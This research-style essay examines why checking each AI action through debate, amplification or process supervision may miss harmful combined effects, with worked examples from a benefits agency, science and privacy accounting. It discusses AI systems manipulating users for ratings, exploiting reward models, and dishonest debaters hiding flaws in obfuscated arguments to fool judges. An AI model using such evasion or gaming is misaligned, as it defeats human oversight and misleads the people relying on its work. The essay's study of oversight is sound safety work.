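# Task-level verification and aggregate drift across many verified AI actions

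## What oversight methods check, and why totals are a separate question

Task-level verification means checking one answer, step or episode of an AI system's work and then approving or rejecting it. For example, a bank employee might read each loan decision the bank's AI system drafts, or a software firm's engineers might read each piece of AI-written code before it goes live. The aggregate is the combined result of many such actions in one institution, market or society, such as the bank's whole loan book or the firm's whole program after ten thousand edits.

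Aggregate drift occurs when each AI action passes its check but the combined effect of many actions gradually moves away from what people want. An AI system with its own aims might cause this deliberately, or it might happen unintentionally because many small decisions lean the same way. Researchers have proposed methods such as debate, amplification and process supervision to improve the individual checks. How much these methods reveal about the aggregate depends on what the judge sees in each one.

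### Why people need help to judge AI work

Developers train an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task and using those scores, the reward signal, to adjust the system so that it produces more of what scored well. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where this signal can come from. A program can work out who won a game of Go, and a person can watch a car and judge whether it drove well. They call other tasks, such as designing a transit system or setting economic policy, "beyond human scale" because no single person can take in enough of what is going on to judge the work. Economic growth could be measured some years later, but a system that waits years for each score learns very slowly. These hard examples are mostly aggregates, which can't be judged from a single part, such as one bus journey in a transit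 system.

Errors in the signal matter because training reinforces whatever the signal rewards, including mistakes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe work, such as weighing up a body of related evidence, that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Systematic errors go in the same direction each time, so collecting more judgements does not average them out. They argue that if developers train on human approval in such cases, the remaining mistakes will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

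Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work too difficult or too plentiful to judge unaided. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe the problem as giving accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect AI to produce more than people have time to review long before its output becomes too difficult for an expert to understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code, and Anthropic's figure that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves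 the output, which the person can do without understanding it.

*READY or Not* (2026) warns that a rule requiring human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot really do the checking. Better methods have not filled this gap so far. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Debate, amplification and process supervision

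*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game between two AI systems. Both receive the same question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which debater gave the most useful true information, and the winner gets the reward. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument without surveying everything that bears on the choice. The method rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Buhl and colleagues try to turn that hope into a cap on the share of bad outputs. The unit judged is a single answer, or a single action when the system acts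 in the world. Irving and colleagues call for a separate debate over each action and treat each debate as an independent game. The judge sees the question, the two answers and the statements. If the question comes with more material than a person can read, the judge sees only the extracts that the debaters reveal.

Amplification trains an AI assistant on the work of a small team, consisting of a person and several copies of the assistant. To answer a hard question, the person poses a series of sub-questions, each answered by a copy of the assistant, and after a fixed number of rounds writes an answer to the original question. The assistant learns to predict the team's answers, and the cycle repeats with the person using the improved assistant. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the assistant will come to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the person.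 The person handles individual sub-questions and the way their answers combine. They see those answers and whatever small parts of the background material they choose to open, because the method is meant to work on material too large for anyone to read whole. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program instead of a person to split up the questions. They acknowledge that these tests do not show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks.

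Process supervision rewards each step of a piece of work, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two on mathematics problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People marked each step of 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels. The OpenAI researchers trained a second model, called a process reward model, to predict those labels, and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Picking the top-scored solution from many candidates gave the right answer on 78.2% of test problems, well ahead of the same procedure with a reward model trained on final results. The process reward model judges one step at a time, using the question q, the earlier steps and the step itself, xₜ, which *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated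 Process Supervision* (2024) writes as PRM([q, x₁…xₜ₋₁], xₜ). Multiplying the step scores makes sense in mathematics because a complete solution with no wrong steps is right. It is much less clear that this holds for other kinds of work. The reward model can also be wrong, and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a system trained directly against one can learn to exploit its quirks without reasoning any better.

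The evidence behind the methods is uneven. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the case for debate as primarily theoretical, and the evidence for process reward models as coming mainly from mathematics and code, where steps often have verifiable answers. Open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such answers. For aggregates, accuracy matters less than the fact that each method gives the judge material only from the current task, and not from the thousand tasks the system handled before it. A person could ask two debaters whether a bank's lending as a whole had become unfair, but someone would first have to think of the question, and the debaters would need records that no single loan file contains.

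### Proxy metrics and Christiano's 2019 essay

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want. An ambulance service that wants to save lives may track how fast its crews arrive, since arrival times are easy to collect and fast crews tend to save more people. Christiano and colleagues state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a metric that can improve a system until people rely on it so heavily that further optimisation does no good or does harm. The ambulance service could improve its figures by stationing every crew in the town centre, where journeys are short and most calls come from, but people in the villages would then wait longer.

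The same law applies to AI systems trained on a proxy. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which a company can measure easily and which usually accompanies long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises satisfaction scores may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A reviewer's approval is also a proxy, for the quality of the work.

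In *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Paul Christiano, who had co-written the debate and amplification papers the year before, extended this worry from a single system to a whole society. The first half of the essay begins by contrasting two tasks involving a voter named Bob. To get Bob to vote for Alice, one can try many kinds of persuasion and keep what works. Trial and error can't help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants, because success can't be measured quickly. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between goals that people can measure over short periods and goals that they cannot, in institutions that already favour what they can measure.

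Christiano expects people to try to harness this power by building proxies for what they care about, and he expects those proxies to diverge from their purposes over time. Police forces that set out to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safe will eventually do so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies will try to use the profits to affect the world, but eventually their advisers will only persuade them that they have had an effect. For a while, people will notice such problems, improve the proxies and impose restrictions. As the system grows more complicated, fixing these problems will become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people will hand that work to trial and error as well, which again optimizes for something easy to measure.

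In this story there may be no discrete point at which everyone recognises that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while. Informed observers disagree about whether the state of affairs is good or bad, and countries that hold back fall behind economically and militarily. Human intentions gradually lose their grip on where society is going, an ending that Christiano calls "going out with a whimper". (The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and has a more violent ending.)

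The essay presents a scenario and an argument for it, but no data. Christiano describes the scenario as one of the two most important problems if people fail at intent alignment, which roughly means getting AI systems to try to do what people want. In the discussion below the essay, he said his median expectation was that people would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman objected there that the halfway state is unstable. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and undo most of the damage, and that people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything. This is a fair objection to the idea of a long, slow decline. It has less force against the earlier part of the scenario, because people can only undo damage they have noticed, and Christiano argues that they may not agree there is any.

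The essay does not describe who checked the systems' individual actions or whether those actions passed, and it mentions neither debate nor amplification. Christiano addressed oversight more directly in a comment, where he imagined systems that do whatever they predict will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. He expected the videos to look fine even after things had gone badly wrong. That could be because each action was harmful and the reviewers missed it, in which case a sharper check, such as debate, might find the harm. Or each action may have been acceptable and the harm may have come from their combined effect, in which case a sharper check on each action would find nothing. The essay is consistent with either explanation.

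### A benefits agency with a million claims

Suppose a government agency pays an allowance to people whose illness or injury keeps them from working. AI caseworkers decide its million claims a year, about four thousand each working day. For each claim, a caseworker reads the file, then pays, refuses or asks for more evidence, and writes down its reasons. A reviewer examines every decision, with whatever help the agency can provide, and approves it. The law is meant to get the money to people who qualify and to no one else. The minister in charge watches a proxy, the average number of days from claim to decision.

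A roofer with an injured back claims benefits from an agency. Under debate, two AI systems argue over whether the agency should pay him, and a judge reads their statements and the extracts they reveal from his file. Under amplification, the reviewer splits the question into whether his savings fall under the limit, whether his doctor's letter is recent enough, and whether he could do lighter work. Under process supervision, someone marks each step of the caseworker's reasoning. If whichever method the agency picks works perfectly, the reviewer knows that the decision about the roofer was proper.

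Some facts about the total follow from a million approvals of this kind, but others do not. If every reviewer correctly confirms that the claimant's savings fall under the limit before the agency pays, then the agency has paid nobody over the limit. But asking for a second doctor's letter may be reasonable in any one file, and if caseworkers ask for one in 300,000 files, some of the sickest claimants will give up before anyone decides their case. The agency will then pay fewer of the people the law exists for, and no single file shows how many letters caseworkers requested in total. This is a composition gap, in which every action passes its local check but the aggregate fails its own standard.

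Bowkis and colleagues describe something similar in AI safety research. A team can combine correct results, each with its uncertainty fairly stated, into an overconfident verdict that the next AI system is safe, because it treats the uncertainties as independent when they share causes. The researchers add that existing protocols such as debate may not help, because there is no good way to combine this kind of evidence. The parallel with a benefits agency is loose, since their subject is evidence and the agency makes decisions. But in both cases people have checked only the individual pieces, so all of the agency's million checks could pass without anyone having checked the total.

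## When approved actions add up to a result nobody approved

The benefits agency's trouble with doctors' letters has a general form. Suppose an AI system takes N actions, a₁, …, a_N, and the reviewer of each action aᵢ has material cᵢ about that case. Let V be the local standard, where V(aᵢ, cᵢ) is true when aᵢ is acceptable given its own file, and let W be the standard for all N actions together. A composition gap exists when V(aᵢ, cᵢ) is true for every i but W(a₁, …, a_N) is false. In the agency, V is true when asking for a second letter is reasonable in that file, and W is true when nearly everyone who qualifies gets paid.

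V is the standard itself, so a reviewer can be wrong about whether an action meets it. If a reviewer approves a payment to someone whose savings are over the limit, V is false and the agency has a missed local error. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that even a very small failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. At one wrongful payment in 100,000 claims, the agency would make ten a year. A better reviewer could find those ten, because the evidence against each is in its own file. In a composition gap, W fails even though a perfect reviewer would approve every action.

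Großmann treats this as a separate problem. He writes that "Alignment does not compose," meaning that systems that each do what people intend can still form a group that does not. He concedes that none of the experiments he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments therefore can't cleanly distinguish a failure that comes from combining aligned agents from an accumulation of small faults in individual agents.

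A single catastrophic act also differs from a composition gap, in which no action would do the damage alone. If an AI caseworker wiped the agency's payment records, that would do the damage whatever happened in the other 999,999 cases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the most consequential failure of AI safety may be the slow loss of the ways people and institutions detect, contest and correct errors. An agency could slowly lose a working appeals system without producing any single output that an investigator could blame.

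The similar phrase "compositionality gap" comes from research on how language models answer questions. It refers to the share of multi-step questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers all the sub-questions correctly. For example, a model may know who recorded a song and when that singer was born, yet give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the singer who recorded the song. Anyone can catch this error in a single answer by looking up the year.

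Adding "and the total stays acceptable" to V would remove any composition gap, but the reviewer would then need to know the total, which a single file doesn't contain. Whether a gap exists therefore depends on what information the check uses. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) gives an example from 5,280 test episodes with AI agents. A local guard let through 22 violations that a second guard prevented by also tracking provenance (where things had come from). The count is small, but the second guard succeeded because it had more information about earlier events.

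### Kahn's small decisions

This problem is much older than today's AI systems. Economist Alfred Kahn's *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966) describes markets in which many small, sensible purchases lead to a large outcome that the buyers would not have chosen. If a hundred consumers each choose option x, their choices may produce a market outcome X that is a hundred times as large. Kahn argued that the same hundred people might have voted against X if asked. Buyers can lose out, he explained, because each choice they face is so narrow (passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, 2016).

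Transport was one of Kahn's examples. A traveller who drives or flies is deciding about only one journey. Over the years, these decisions direct money into roads and airports, the trains get worse, and later travellers no longer have a good railway to choose. According to a summary on the website Living Economics, Kahn argued that people might have chosen trains often enough to change the mix of transport if some of the money for roads and air travel had been equally available to improve the railways. Travellers can't choose how that money is divided when they buy a ticket. A government could put the choice to voters, but the summary adds that special interests or a lack of foresight often prevent this.

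Kahn's travellers have no reviewer, since each judges only whether the journey suits them. His argument still suggests where W might come from. A total fails if the people who contributed to it would, if asked, have rejected it as a whole. Kahn also noticed that businesses often do add up small decisions, because they have to forecast what large numbers of customers will do. But a railway company adds up ticket revenue, which hardly reflects the train's value to people who usually drive and want it mainly for days when the roads are icy.

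### Small leans that add up

A composition gap arises most simply when small errors add up. Suppose the rules let the agency's caseworkers set a claimant's first payment anywhere within a range, and the reviewer approves any amount in that range. Two careful caseworkers would often differ by about £100. The AI caseworkers' payments are on average £1 lower than a panel of experts would pay, with a standard deviation of about £100. In units of £100, each decision has noise of σ = 1 and a lean, or systematic error, of μ = 0.01.

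Independent random errors partly cancel, so their typical total is σ√N. The lean never cancels, so its total is μN.

| Number of decisions | Total lean | Typical total noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

After a million decisions, the agency has underpaid claimants by about £1 million, while chance would typically account for only £100,000 either way. The lean exceeds the noise after N = (σ/μ)² decisions, which here is 10,000. A small office that handles a hundred claims would never notice the lean and would have little reason to care. The reviewer of a single file can't notice it either, because careful people's decisions differ by £100 anyway. In most files there is nothing to correct, since a payment £1 higher would have been no more proper. If the rules fixed an exact amount, each missing pound would be a local error and a stricter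 check could catch it. The gap exists because V allows some discretion, as most rules about people's needs have to.

The noise column also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful when one model makes every decision. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical total noise becomes σ√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)). A correlation of 0.0001 is too weak to notice by comparing two files, but over a million decisions it raises the noise from 1,000 to about 10,050. Correlated errors can therefore shift the total as much as the lean does, but in a direction nobody can predict. For example, an update might make the model slightly harsher to everyone for a few months.

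Scientific publishing may be a real example of this kind of drift. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025, using a program that detects AI use from titles and abstracts. Over the whole period, an average of 74% of the medical papers and 77% of the social science papers reported only statistically significant results. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, that share rose sharply in both fields, and medicine overtook social science. A paper with only significant results can be correct, so a referee may have no reason to reject it. But if papers that found no effect become rarer, readers of the whole literature will overestimate how often treatments work. The paper attributes the rise to language models. The timing fits, but detecting AI use from titles and abstracts can't show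 what the same scientists would have written without it.

### Damage that starts at a threshold

In the payments example, every file contributes a little to the harm. In other cases, no file contributes anything until the total passes some limit. Suppose the agency can hear 400 appeals a day. When 390 arrive each day, it hears them all promptly, and one more would delay nobody. Then AI assistants start helping refused claimants write appeals, each with a real argument, and 500 arrive each day. The backlog grows by 100 each working day and reaches 25,000 after 250 working days. Someone who appeals then will wait more than twelve weeks. The appeals are no worse than before, so an official who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

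Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*. They class a single toxic output as an alignment problem, and a million coherent submissions that break no policy but overwhelm an agency as a sociopolitical risk. They mean a threat to a society's capacity to work out what it wants and to get it through accountable institutions. They assume throughout that the AI systems do what people intend and have good values.

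They argue that public bodies have long relied on the time it takes to comment on a proposed regulation or file an appeal to keep the volume within what staff can read. AI removes most of that effort, but many agencies still have a legal duty to accept and process every submission. Each person then does best by submitting more, which slows the process for everyone. Agencies can filter submissions, but a filter strict enough to control the volume also rejects some genuine citizens. Complicated forms and paid priority channels would reduce the volume too, but they would disadvantage people with the least money and time.

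This is a position paper with no new data, and some of its examples fit better than others. Its clearest real example of a flood happened without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists swamped local election offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to shift substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. The case shows that requests can overwhelm such a channel, and it is reasonable to expect AI to make this easier. The opening example is weaker. In January 2024, calls with a fake voice of President Biden urged an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters to save their vote for November. Each call was deceptive, so a good check on a single call would have rejected it. The flood of comments is also an ambiguous example if one citizen generates thousands, because the company that runs the AI system could see them all in one account. If ten thousand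 citizens each ask for one comment, no account looks unusual and the composition gap is real.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also consider the objection that institutions will adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. They reply that AI is shortening the time institutions have to adapt from decades to years. The objection has some force against the appeals example, since a backlog is easy to see and the agency can hire more people to hear appeals, but it is weaker where the joint effect is hard to see.

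Großmann gives the example of a small hacking group that knows how to attack familiar systems and would normally give up on a target with unfamiliar software. An AI system explains how the software is organised, interprets some logs and helps adapt existing code, all of which it might properly do for an ordinary engineer. Together, the answers remove the one obstacle to the attack. The company behind the AI system could miss this even if it saw every answer, because it may not know which missing skill was holding the group back.

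The combined effect of approved actions can also change the records reviewers check. Großmann describes 2018 work by Ensign and colleagues on a predictive policing program that sends more police to areas with more recorded crime. The officers then record more crime there, and the program uses the new records to send still more officers. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can grow out of control even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Each dispatch makes sense given the records at the time, but a reviewer who checked it against those records would be relying on evidence that earlier dispatches had skewed.

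### Good choices that are too alike

Suppose ten research teams want to cure the same disease and there are ten possible approaches. The most promising has a 30% chance of working, each of the others has a 20% chance, and the approaches succeed or fail independently. Every team asks an AI system which approach to try, and it correctly names the most promising. If all ten teams follow the advice, and extra teams on one approach add nothing, the chance of a cure is 30%. If each team took a different approach, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8⁹, or about 91%. A reviewer would approve all ten recommendations, and there is no bias to correct because the AI system estimated every chance accurately.

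Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for something similar in real research in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. Their study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise which papers had used AI from their titles and abstracts. It scored 0.875 out of 1 against the judgement of human experts on F1, a measure that counts both missed papers and false alarms. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period came before chatbots, so the most common tools were older ones such as convolutional neural networks, which are often used to classify images.

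By the usual tests for a single paper or a single career, using AI was a good choice for scientists. Those who used it published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. Papers that used AI were also more likely to appear in the most-cited quarter of journals.

To compare breadth, the researchers used a second model to turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, found the centre c of each batch, and measured how far the most distant paper p lay from it:

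knowledge extent = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ − c‖

They repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent of the AI batches was 4.63% smaller overall, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. Extent depends on the most distant paper, so one odd paper can change it, but a second measure, of how evenly the papers were spread, showed a difference in the same direction.

The researchers also measured how much ground each paper covered together with the later papers that cited it, and these families were 3.46% wider on average for AI papers than for other papers. This bears directly on the composition gap, because single AI papers were not leading to narrower work, yet AI papers as a group covered less ground. AI work was concentrated in topics with plentiful data, while a topic's funding priority and original impact had almost no relation to how much AI its researchers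 used. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problems without building on one another's results.

The 4.63% comes from comparing batches of AI papers with equal batches of other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole shrank by that amount over time. Such a drop is very unlikely with AI in only 0.75% of the papers, although the abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". The researchers acknowledge that their method misses AI use that a paper doesn't mention, that fields outside the natural sciences may differ, and that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who already worked on data-rich problems may simply have been the first to find AI useful.

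Other evidence is mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites both these results and findings that AI drew attention to less-explored areas in particular research settings. It also describes economic models by Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in familiar areas, and only more capable AI leads them to attempt novel work. In medicine, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports that language models first widened the range of research and later narrowed it. It is plausible that scientists using AI make choices that are individually good but too alike, but the size and cause of the effect are still unsettled.

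The same problem can affect public opinion. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all repeat one AI assistant that is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about a weaker version of this, in which many journalists, politicians and ordinary citizens take their framing from a few similar models. They grant that voters were never fully independent, since people have always shared newspapers and broadcasters, but argue that AI assistants reach into more of daily life and that competitors can't publicly correct what an assistant tells someone in private. Companies do have a commercial reason to build models with more varied ideas for research, but the researchers expect that pressure to be weak in areas such as government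 communications and legal work, where people prefer consistent and cautious language.

### Limits that nobody passed on

Sometimes approved actions together break a limit because nobody told any of the AI systems about it. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, one in each wing, and either could power the whole building. Each wing has its own AI scheduler, which is instructed to book the generator's annual service on a day when that wing has no surgery. Both choose the same Tuesday, and the hospital spends the morning without backup power. Both schedulers followed their instructions, but nobody had included the rule that one generator must always be available, perhaps because the same engineer used to make both bookings and never needed to write it down.

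This composition gap involves only two actions, so a gap doesn't require a huge number of them. It is also easier to fix than the earlier examples, because a shared calendar can enforce the rule once someone remembers it. The difficulty is knowing which unwritten rules an institution has been relying on. The effort of writing an appeal served as one by limiting the number of appeals, and no one had to state that limit until AI removed the effort.

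*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, argues that making a component more reliable does not guarantee safer behaviour from the whole system. For example, it says that more accurate classification can perfect automated surveillance. A police force might test each of its camera systems for accuracy and approve them all. If no one has limited how much of the city's life the force may record, each improvement in accuracy makes the surveillance as a whole more intrusive.

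Telling agents about a limit can help, but it may also change how they behave. In a separate experiment with a shared resource, *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* found that AI agents changed their requests when they learned the numerical cap, even though the enforcement mechanism stayed the same. A limit can also get lost as agents on a team hand work to one another. An institution that relies on its agents to respect a total therefore also needs a mechanism to enforce it.

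### A total that a local check can enforce

Some totals follow from local checks, as with the agency's savings limit. Privacy is another example, because mathematicians have worked out how small losses accumulate.

Suppose the agency answers statisticians' questions about its claimants, such as how many people in a district have back injuries. It adds a little random noise to each answer so that no one can tell whether the injured roofer is in the data. Differential privacy makes this precise. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A procedure M has privacy loss of at most ε if, for every set S of possible answers,

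P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.01, adding the roofer's record makes any answer at most about 1% more likely. This protects the roofer very well when a statistician asks one question, but a statistician who asks many can combine the answers.

The basic composition theorem adds up the losses. Ten thousand queries at 0.01 each cost at most 100. Since e¹⁰⁰ is a number with 44 digits, a bound of that size promises the roofer nothing. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower figure in return for a small slack δ, which is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails. For k queries,

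total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ of one in a million, the first term is about 5.3 and the second about 1.0, for a total of about 6.3. The first term resembles the noise in the agency's payments. It grows with √k because the amount each answer reveals varies at random, and these variations partly cancel. The second term resembles the lean. It grows with k because it comes from a small average loss per answer, which never cancels. With a million queries, the second term would be larger, at about 100 against 53.

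A total of 6.3 is still poor protection, because some answers could be about 500 times as likely with the roofer's record as without it. The theorem is useful because the agency can know this before it answers anything. It can set a total privacy-loss budget of, say, 1, and have a program keep a running total and refuse any query that would exceed the budget. If each query adds 0.01, simple addition allows 100 queries, and the advanced theorem, with the same slack, allows 337. The program doesn't need a copy of the earlier answers or any information about what the statistician is trying to find out. The bound holds even if the statistician chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

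This still checks one action at a time, but it also uses a number that summarises everything earlier. It works because the agency can calculate each query's loss beforehand and because the rule for combining losses holds in the worst case. It also requires every query to pass through the same ledger. If the tax office also holds the roofer's record and keeps a separate budget of 1, the combined loss can reach 2 while both ledgers remain within their limits.

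Nobody has a comparable rule for "good for society". No accepted unit exists for the social harm of one decision, and the appeals example shows why assigning a fixed amount of harm to each action would fail. When 390 people appeal in a day, one more appeal delays nobody else, but once the agency is over its limit of 400, each new appeal delays everyone behind it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the societal effects of AI as diffuse, and reports that researchers find it hard to study or forecast them in areas such as education, labour and equality. Different companies also run the systems that contribute to these effects, so even with a good unit, they would need a shared record.

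People also disagree about what the combined result should be. Hao and colleagues find the narrower range of AI research worrying, but accept that more overlapping work may help scientists replicate results and reach practical solutions sooner. Großmann adds that values differ between groups and change over time, partly because of AI, so a standard people agree on today might not suit them after years of living with these systems.

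The agency could settle for a budget on something it can count, such as the number of second doctor's letters its caseworkers may request each month. A program could enforce that limit as it does for privacy. But the number of letters is a proxy metric, and caseworkers who reach the limit might refuse doubtful claims instead. The agency would still have to check separately whether sick people were getting their money.

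## What debate guarantees about many answers taken together

A debate over one decision at the benefits agency can show, at best, that the decision was proper. The agency might also hope that training its AI caseworkers through many thousands of debates would make them wrong in at most one decision in a thousand. It could then work out how much harm wrong decisions might do in a year. Researchers have tried to prove a limit on the total harm from wrong answers. The most detailed attempt depends on several unproven assumptions, and it doesn't cover harm from combining right answers.

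### Arguing down to one checkable claim

In recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change that an AI system has made to a program. One debater defends the change, and a critic claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic points to a step that uses a library (ready-made code from elsewhere) and says the library behaves differently. When the defender cites the library's documentation, the critic replies that the company runs another version. A person can quickly check the version without reading the rest of the change.

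A debate follows only one of many possible lines of argument. If every claim splits into q smaller ones, and the splitting continues for d levels, the full tree ends in q^d claims, or a million with ten sub-claims and six levels. Buhl and colleagues hypothesise that a judge who examined every branch would usually reach the truth, but nobody has time to do so. They compare a debate to a game of Go, which follows only one sequence of moves but still gives evidence about which player is better.

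This works only if both debaters play well, so developers try to train them to an equilibrium, where neither can raise its expected reward by changing its own policy, meaning what it would do in every possible debate. If the rules make honesty the most rewarding policy against a strong opponent, debaters at equilibrium will answer honestly, even on questions whose full argument no judge could read. Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that, with perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time.

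### Flaws that neither debater can find

Perfect play can require unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose the debater claims that a 600-digit number x is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that x isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time.

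The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Nine of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false but can only guess which to challenge. If it guesses correctly, its opponent divides that range into ten more. After six levels, the chance that the honest debater has guessed correctly every time is one in a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

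An earlier protocol from 2024 avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. But this gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, that most of the argument never has to be written.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead let the honest side say how unsure it is. A prover answers the question, and an estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. In each round, the prover splits the current claim into sub-claims and says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim was too high, too low or about right. The estimator then gives probabilities for the sub-claims, which may imply a different probability for the current claim. If the prover was right about the direction of the change, it gains in proportion to the difference. If it was wrong about the direction, it loses. The prover chooses one sub-claim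 for the next round, and a human judges the last one.

In the prime number example, the estimator runs the fast test and finds that x is almost certainly not prime. It gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimator's figure is off by only 0.1. At the next level, the error is at most 0.01. The prover can't point to any large error, so it gets almost no reward for its false claim.

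An honest prover also has to be able to win, and this requires a stability assumption. Let z be the correct answers to the sub-claims, and suppose someone alters them at random so that each has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The split is stable with constant s if, for every ε and every way of making such alterations,

P(the answer to the main claim changes) ≤ s × ε

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. Someone would have to reverse 17 of the supporting papers to overturn the majority. If they chose the 17 at random, each supporting paper would have a 17/66 chance of being reversed, about one in four, so s is about 4. If only 50 papers support the claim, reversing one is enough, so each has a one-in-fifty chance of being reversed and s is 50. In the second case, a dishonest estimator could deny the true claim while being off by only 2% on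 any paper, so the honest prover would have no large error to expose.

The protocol therefore tends to reject true claims that rest on fragile arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety, and argue that people should be suspicious when a conclusion depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right. This is reasonable for scientific evidence, but most mathematical proofs are fragile, since one wrong step can ruin them. For mathematical sub-claims, the researchers suggest that debaters could write proofs in a language that a computer can check.

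The main theorem is that, under these assumptions, a prover at equilibrium answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly if it can answer the sub-claims it raises. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier version of the theorem that was caused by the definition of stability. The proof allows the estimator's effort to grow in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and has 90 digits for 99 papers considered at once, so the guarantee is practical only when debaters split claims into a few parts at a time.

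The small fraction is an average over all questions, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If the benefits agency's caseworkers are wrong in 0.1% of a million claims, they make 1,000 mistakes. The average error rate is the same whether those mistakes are scattered across the country or include every claimant with one rare illness.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover splits its claim into parts and states an answer to each. If its opponent shows that the split is too sensitive, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random for the next round, with odds based on how much each part affects the conclusion. If the prover falsely says that 66 of the 99 papers support its claim, at least 17 of those 66 statements must be false, so one picked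 at random is false at least a quarter of the time.

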